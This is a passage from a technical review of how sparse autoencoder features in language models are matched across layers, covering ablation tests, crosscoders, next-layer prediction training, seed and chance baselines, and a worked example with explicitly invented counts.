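apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the target's mean activation is 0.1 over all tokens, 0.5 when $s$ is active, 0.7 when $u$ is active and 3.0 when both are. If the two effects simply added, the last figure would be 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.1. The excess is 1.9, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 the score is 3.8. A high score is thus AND-like. In an OR-like relation, where either source alone brings the mean to 3.0 and both together do no more, the score would be −5.8.

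A high interaction score shows only correlation, so Droste and colleagues then ran an ablation. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, they subtracted $u$'s decoded contribution from the MLP output and re-encoded the resulting hidden state. They counted the effect as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least 2 standard deviations.

Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, the target $t$ had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both $s$ and $u$, and in 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. Among triples in which $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, almost five times the overall rate, but these triples accounted for only 6% of all strong effects.

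A smaller test on Gemma 3 4B, a newer and larger Google model, gave a weaker result. For layers 21 and 22, the researchers ran the ablation on only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. They found 12,139 strong effects, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of them. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the Gemma 3 figure comes from a preselected subset.

The Gemma test also shows that a fixed cosine cutoff can make cosine look worse than it is. Ranking triples by the cosine between $u$ and $t$ instead and taking the top 30,000 recovered 68.2% of the strong effects, while ranking by the cosine between $s$ and $t$ recovered only 13.8%. Laptev and colleagues use the best match rather than a fixed cutoff, so their method may find many of the MLP sources that a cutoff of 0.7 would miss.

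The "strong" effects may also be smaller than they sound. An average feature in the Pythia autoencoders is active on about 0.3% of tokens, since TopK keeps 100 of 33,024 features per token. If it always has the same activation when active, and the standard deviation covers all tokens, 2 standard deviations are only about 11% of that activation. For a feature active on 10% of tokens, they are 60%. Rare targets therefore meet the criterion more easily, and many of the strong effects could be modest reductions.

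The criterion also ignores the direction of the change, so it includes cases where removing $u$ made the target more active. Then $u$ may write in roughly the opposite direction to $t$, and the negative cosine would count as "below 0.7". The total counts triples, so one strong effect of $u$ on $t$ can appear many times, once for each $s$ that passes the filters.

The main ablation removed only $u$, so it can't show that $s$ was necessary. In an additional test, the researchers removed $s$ and found a strong effect on $u$ in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. This suggests that $s$ often helps to activate $u$, which then changes $t$. Such a chain differs from an AND gate, in which $t$ would need direct contributions from both $s$ and $u$. To tell these apart, researchers could remove $s$ while holding $u$ fixed and see whether $t$ still changes.

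The experiment is still good evidence that pairwise cosine misses many causes of downstream features, but not that it is a poor method for finding continuations. Droste and colleagues describe the Gemma result as only qualified support and have not yet tested attention or other pairs of layers.

### Learning the links during training

Another approach is to train one shared dictionary for several layers, so that features don't have to be matched afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced this method, called crosscoders, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). But a shared dictionary doesn't guarantee that features actually span layers. *fmxcoders*, a later paper on crosscoders, found that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation.

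Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train its features to predict those of the next layer. In the first of two training phases, each layer's features learn to predict the next hidden state, with 64 features active per token. The second phase allows only 32 active features and works backward from the last layer, which learns to reproduce the model's output. Each earlier layer then predicts the next hidden state as $\hat{h}$, the next layer's encoder turns $\hat{h}$ into predicted features $\hat{z}$, and training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{z}$ and the actual features $z$.

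To measure how concentrated the links are, they use the table of encoder–decoder products, $M_{ji}$, between upstream feature $i$ and downstream feature $j$. They turn each upstream feature's couplings into shares,

$$p_{ji} = \frac{|M_{ji}|}{\sum_{j'} |M_{j'i}|},$$

and report the total of the five largest. They also report the effective number of links, $\exp(-\sum_j p_{ji} \ln p_{ji})$, which is $n$ when $n$ downstream features share the coupling equally. These are the averages for two of their eight models:

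| Method | GPT-2 small: top five | GPT-2 small: effective links | GPT-2 Large: top five | GPT-2 Large: effective links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoders | 20.6% | 51.2 | 23.1% | 45.1 |
| Crosscoders | 34.5% | 25.6 | 37.4% | 21.9 |
| Next-layer prediction | 49.5% | 16.2 | 54.5% | 13.2 |

Next-layer prediction had the most concentrated links in all eight models. However, the top-five share can't distinguish a single successor from a split into five, since both would score 100%. The effective number can, but neither measure detects merges, because each is calculated for one upstream feature at a time. Both also ignore signs, so a downstream feature that the upstream one suppresses still counts as a link.

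In one example of a split in GPT-2 Large, a feature for speech had its main links to a feature for what someone says (22% of its coupling) and another for who says it (18%). In a merge, two attribution features had 19% and 21% of their coupling with the same successor. By comparison, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" persisted from layer 14 to layer 17, and its strongest link held 27% to 31% of its coupling at each step. Even the clearest links account for less than a third of a feature's coupling, and the split and the merge are interpretations of a few selected chains.

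Kaneko and colleagues caution that these measures overlap with the training objective, so better scores show mainly that the training worked as intended. One of their controls, a learned direct map from one layer's features to the next, shows that concentration can be misleading. Its top-five share averaged 76.6% over the eight models, compared with 53.7% for the main method. But the control's upstream pre-activations explained only 31% of the variation in the downstream ones, compared with 59% for the main method. Using the upstream hidden state as the prediction gave 32%, so the control's concentrated links had not made the features at the two layers any more predictable from each other.

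The researchers therefore put more weight on tests that the training does not optimise directly. In seven of the eight models, removing the most active features changed the model's output more than removing those of autoencoders trained to preserve that output. In a small test on GPT-2 Large, a language model judged that 72% of features represented the same concept as their strongest successors, compared with 48% for the output-trained autoencoders and 2% for random pairs. The researchers call this test preliminary, as it used only 50 features per method and relied on written descriptions.

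The training could also change how often features split. In the worked example, U's activation alone can't predict whether D1 or D2 will be active. If the upstream hidden state already contains that information, training for prediction should favour two upstream features over one, and the split would become two one-to-one matches. This would make features easier to follow, but researchers could not use the number of splits to estimate how often features split in ordinary autoencoders.

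## Features with no counterpart

Nearest-neighbour matching and permutation matching always return a partner, however poor the match. Features can be unmatched only if researchers add a rule for rejecting pairs, so the number of unmatched features depends on that rule as well as on the model.

### Gone, missed or learned in another form

A feature may lack a good match because a layer has erased it by writing in the opposite direction, reducing the feature's component in the residual stream to zero.

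The feature may also still be in the hidden state but missing from the downstream dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) summarises evidence that autoencoders miss many features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Other researchers found that a linear map from the hidden state could predict a large part of an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which suggests that the error contains features the autoencoder never learned. O'Neill and colleagues attribute these gaps to broad training data, because a dictionary of limited size fills up with common patterns. Their autoencoders, trained only on medical text, explained up to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's.

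Finally, the downstream autoencoder may have learned the feature in another form. A split is one example, since a strict correlation cutoff can make the parent seem to disappear. Another is a different choice of directions within the same space. Suppose three upstream features have the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three downstream features have

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

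The three upstream features are perpendicular directions in the same three-dimensional space as the three downstream features, which are also perpendicular to each other, but the highest cosine between an upstream and a downstream feature is 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.7, all three upstream features would seem to disappear and all three downstream features would seem to be new.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in real autoencoders. Features that rarely recurred when an autoencoder was retrained from a new seed still spanned much the same subspace in every run. They then reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80 unrestricted features. Each of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders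 did find the plane. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Only in the first case has the model lost the feature. A low matching score is the same in all three.

### Appearing and disappearing in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through a layer if at least one feature at the next layer has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with it. They say that an upstream feature with no such counterpart disappears, and a downstream feature with none appears. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. The researchers suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

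These shares depend heavily on the cutoff, and 0.95 is so strict that many features would probably fall below it even when compared with features from a retrained autoencoder for the same layer. The 80% is therefore better read as the share of features without a near-identical counterpart than as the share that the model discards.

### Cutoffs on squared error and cosine

In an appendix, Balagansky and colleagues tested a rule that ranks matched pairs by the squared error between their folded weights and splits them at a chosen quantile $q$. Upstream features in pairs below the quantile pass their activations to their downstream partners, while the rest keep their upstream decoder directions. The rule reduces to ordinary SAE Match at $q = 1$ and to the upstream autoencoder's reconstruction with the downstream decoder's bias at $q = 0$.

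Explained variance was generally higher when the rule accepted only low-error pairs, and Balagansky and colleagues concluded that the error reflects similarity in meaning. However, lowering $q$ also makes the result more like the upstream reconstruction, which did as well as matching or better in their other tests. They could have separated the two effects by passing on the same number of randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

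A quantile threshold can't be used to count unmatched features because it fixes their number in advance. With $q = 0.8$, it rejects 20% of pairs whether the two dictionaries are almost identical or unrelated.

A fixed cutoff on squared error avoids this problem but doesn't work across layers. If two features have the same threshold $\theta$ and a decoder cosine of 0.9, their folded decoder directions have a squared error of

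$$2\theta^2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2\,\theta^2.$$

The matching error is 0.2 for a pair of features with a threshold of 1 and 1.8 for a pair with a threshold of 3. A cutoff of 1 would accept the first pair and reject the second, although their directions match equally well. Thresholds in Gemma Scope rise with depth, so a cutoff tuned on early layers would reject good matches in later ones. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the variation in errors between layers to such differences in the scale of the weights. Dividing each layer's thresholds by their average before folding would remove the difference in overall scale.

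Cosine similarity has no such scale, but Laptev and colleagues still set their cutoffs for "high" and "low" scores separately for each layer. Separate cutoffs make sense if directions rotate more in some layers than in others. They also make layers hard to compare, because a lower cutoff in layers that are harder to match could hide a real increase in unmatched features.

### What "From nowhere" means

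Laptev and colleagues assign a feature to their "From nowhere" group based on whether its best matches are active on a particular token, regardless of how similar those matches are to the feature. The size of the group is therefore not a count of unmatched features.

A feature can count as "From nowhere" even when it has a good match. Suppose a downstream feature merges two upstream features that are equally common and never active together. Backward matching finds only one of them, so if the downstream feature has no active match in the MLP or attention output, it will count as "From nowhere" on half of its tokens, even though the previous residual stream explains all of them. A small difference in thresholds can have the same effect on tokens where the upstream feature falls just short of activating.

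A feature with a poor match can also be left out of the group if its match happens to be active. This should be uncommon for the residual stream, where a typical Gemma Scope autoencoder has about 70 of its 16,384 features active on a token, so an arbitrary match would be active only about 0.4% of the time. The group is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the chosen predecessors fail to account for a feature's activity, but not of how many features lack a predecessor.

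### When two searches agree

Some rules reject pairs without a numerical cutoff. One requires two features to be each other's nearest neighbours. This is less strict than it sounds, because about half the features in two unrelated dictionaries would pass.

To see why, suppose that each dictionary has $n$ features and that all $n^2$ scores are independent random numbers. A pair is mutual if its score is the highest in both its row and its column, which together contain $2n - 1$ scores. The probability of this is $1/(2n-1)$, so the expected number of mutual pairs is

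$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

For dictionaries of 16,384 features, chance alone produces about 8,192 pairs. The rule therefore also needs a minimum score, such as the cosine of 0.7 in the study of pruned models.

Another rule, from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, computes one permutation from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions. It counts a feature as shared only if both permutations give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

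Agreement on a partner is much weaker evidence than a high cosine, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) shows. The paper compares an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the available data with one trained on all of it. It proves that their features converge as the amount of data grows, up to a reordering, under four conditions:

- Both autoencoders have the same training objective.
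- Their average losses on the training data converge to the same long-run average.
- Training gets ever closer to the best possible solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same features.

The last condition is strong, since autoencoders may have several equally good ways to describe the same subspace. If the best encoder and decoder matchings are also unique by a fixed margin and pair each feature's two directions consistently, the probability that they agree approaches 1. But with limited data, they can agree on a partner even when the similarity is low. For example, if a feature's best candidate has an encoder cosine of 0.30 and a decoder cosine of 0.35, and every other candidate scores below 0.10, both matchings will probably choose that candidate.

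The paper measured the gap at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by comparing autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK, one of the types tested, applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token.

| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Both matchings agree | They agree and both cosines exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
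| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

For BatchTopK with 5 million tokens, only about one in 45 features had a close counterpart, though two-thirds would count as matched if agreement were the only criterion.

Agreement is also weak evidence because the two matchings are not independent. If every feature's encoder direction were the same as its decoder direction, the two matchings would be identical for any pair of dictionaries, even unrelated ones. Gemma Scope's encoder and decoder directions are fairly close in many layers, so agreement should be easy to reach there.

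The agreement rates may also be partly due to the autoencoders starting from the same random weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both features have the same index (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely if the initial weights had been different. The pair with index 2782 has an average cosine below 0.2. One of its features responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting such as LaTeX code. Both matchings may have picked this pair because the two features still slightly resemble their shared initial weights.

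### Searching the reconstruction error

If the downstream autoencoder has simply failed to learn a feature, the feature should turn up in its reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues looked for vanished features there:

1. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and noted each time a feature reached at least 10% of its maximum activation.
2. On each of those tokens, they encoded and decoded the next layer's hidden state with that layer's autoencoder, and subtracted the reconstruction from the true state.
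3. They took the dot product of this error with the upstream feature's decoder direction.
4. They compared the result with the upstream feature's activation.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 6, the next layer leaves it unchanged, and the downstream autoencoder misses it completely. The error then contains 6 times the feature's decoder direction, which adds 6 to the error's dot product with that direction. Over many tokens, the dot product should rise with the activation. Balcells and colleagues saw no evidence of this for the features that had disappeared. They concluded that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they had split or merged.

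The result is good evidence against the explanation that the residual stream carries the features forward in the same direction and the autoencoder fails to capture them. But the information could still be present in a different direction. If a feature's direction turned by 80 degrees, only 17% of its strength would remain along the old direction.

Several downstream features could also combine to reconstruct most of an upstream feature without any of them matching it. In the three-dimensional example, an upstream feature could have direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 6. Because activations can't be negative, the downstream autoencoder would reconstruct it best by giving its first two features an activation of 4 each. Their sum is (5.33, 1.33, 1.33), which leaves an error of only 0.67 along the original direction. The upstream feature would have no match above 0.7 and would hardly show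 up in the error.

For this test, Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as having disappeared if its necessity was below 0.4 for every feature at the next layer, rather than using the 0.95 correlation cutoff. In a clean split, each child has a necessity of 1, so the parent would not count as having disappeared. In a merge, an upstream feature could count if it accounts for less than 40% of the merged feature's tokens. Merging therefore explains the result better than clean splitting.

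The result is compatible with the evidence that reconstruction errors contain many unlearned features. A feature too rare for either layer's autoencoder to learn would be in the error at both layers, but it would not count as having disappeared because it was never in the upstream dictionary.

A more direct test would use linear regression to predict the upstream feature's activation from the whole downstream hidden state. If the prediction is accurate, the information is still there, regardless of its direction or which downstream features represent it. If the prediction is poor, the feature is probably gone, though the layer could have transformed it nonlinearly.

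### When only the random seed changes

Even two autoencoders trained on the same layer, with no model computation between them, can have features that don't match. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. Under the rule that requires agreement and two cosines of at least 0.7, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

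The distribution of cosine similarities between matched features had two peaks. Some features had a close counterpart, while others, called orphans, were matched to a largely unrelated feature. The average cosine was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 when they disagreed. Using each feature's maximum cosine instead of a permutation left the fraction of shared features essentially unchanged.

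The match rate between autoencoders trained on the same layer with different seeds is the natural baseline for a match rate between layers, because it shows how much mismatch comes from training alone. Suppose 42% of features match between seeds and 40% match between adjacent layers. Since 58% would be unmatched even without a change of layer, the 60% unmatched between layers can't all be attributed to the layer. The Gemma Scope autoencoders reportedly all share one seed, so a baseline from different seeds could be too low for them.

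Orphans can be interpretable. One orphan in the Pythia experiment had a cosine of only 0.10 with its partner, but it detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A downstream autoencoder could miss an equally interpretable feature by chance.

Training more autoencoders can recover some of these features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders instead of two, the share of features found in only one of them fell to about 35%. Training several autoencoders at the downstream layer would help in the same way, since a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

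The share of features that recur across training runs varies widely between autoencoders, so a study's baseline has to come from autoencoders like its own. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted two features as a match if their decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. With 64 active features per token, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. In ReLU autoencoders of similar sparsity, 81% were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, although these autoencoders explained less of the variance.

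*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even larger effect of sparsity. After training on 1 billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A 50% match rate between layers could therefore be poor with 64 active features per token but surprisingly high with 256.

In another set of TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Training noise therefore seems to decrease with depth in GPT-2, whereas the share of appearing and disappearing features increased in Balcells and colleagues' study. If training noise also decreases with depth in their autoencoders, it can't explain the increase, and the later layers probably do change more features. This is only suggestive, however, because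 the two studies used different autoencoders and scores.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 autoencoders for each layer of GPT-2 and found that stable features were also much more likely to have a counterpart at the next layer, defined as a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. A list of unmatched features will therefore contain a disproportionate number that might not have reappeared if the autoencoder had been retrained at the same layer. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, although four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity.

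Researchers may be able to estimate a feature's stability without retraining, which takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single training run predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610.

### A chance baseline

The seed rate estimates how many features would match if the layer did nothing. Researchers also need to know how many would match by chance if no feature had a real counterpart. They can estimate this by shuffling the matches so that each feature is paired with another feature's match.

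*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether removing a feature and removing its match change a vision model's output in the same way. In its three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 real matches in each passed. The study then shuffled the matches three times per setting, and none of the resulting 1,536 pairs in each setting passed.

Shuffling pairs gives too low a cutoff for the matching score, because a real match is the best of thousands of candidates, while a shuffled pair is arbitrary. If features were random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, only about 0.3% of shuffled pairs would pass a cosine cutoff of 0.1. But each feature has 24,576 candidates, about 69 of which would exceed the cutoff by chance, so practically every feature would have a "match". The baseline therefore has to include the search for the best candidate.

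One way to check for false matches is to replace the second dictionary with one that has no real counterparts and rerun the whole matching procedure. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* did this with autoencoders whose decoders were fixed at random directions during training. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the output test. The paper also used autoencoders trained on random data with the same covariance as the real hidden states, which preserves broad patterns in the data but not individual features. One of 5,120 pairs passed.

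To estimate how high the best correlations can get by chance, researchers could keep both dictionaries but pair the upstream activations from one document with the downstream activations from another document of the same length. They would then search for each feature's best match as usual. This pairing preserves each feature's frequency and its tendency to be active several times in the same document. The estimate is especially useful for rare features.

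Readable descriptions can't replace these controls. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions still predicted the activity of many features well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### From a match rate to a claim

Suppose a study matches 10,000 upstream features to the next layer by decoder cosine, with a cutoff of 0.7, and finds a counterpart for 5,500. The raw unmatched rate is 45%. These invented counts show how far that figure could shrink:

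| Measurement | Features |
|---|---|
| Upstream features | 10,000 |
| With a match at the next layer | 5,500 |
| With a match in a random dictionary | 0 |
| With a match in a same-layer autoencoder from a new seed, on average | 7,500 |
| Stable over many seeds | 6,000 |
| Stable, with a match at the next layer | 4,800 |
| Stable and unmatched, but predictable from the next hidden state | 900 |

The random dictionary produced no matches, so the 5,500 matches are not due to chance. Based on the seed baseline, 25% of features would have been unmatched even if the layer had done nothing. If surviving features match at the seed rate of 75%, and no others match, then 0.55/0.75, or about 73%, of features survive the layer. The estimated loss is therefore about 27%, lower than the 45% of features that were unmatched.

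This estimate assumes that stable and unstable features are equally likely to survive, which may be wrong. Looking at the stable features separately is safer. Of the 6,000 stable features, 1,200 (20%) have no match at the next layer. Of the other 4,000 upstream features, 3,300 have no match, but training noise could explain many of these, so the study can't show what happened to them.

For 900 of the 1,200 features with no counterpart, linear regression can accurately predict the upstream activation from the next layer's hidden state. The information is still there, but the downstream autoencoder either missed it or learned it in another form. The layer may have erased the other 300, which are 5% of the stable features.

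The study could then report that 20% of stable features had no close counterpart in the next layer's dictionary, and that about 5% could not be recovered linearly from that layer's hidden state. It should give the cutoff with both figures, because with a cutoff of 0.8, fewer features would count as stable and fewer would have a match.
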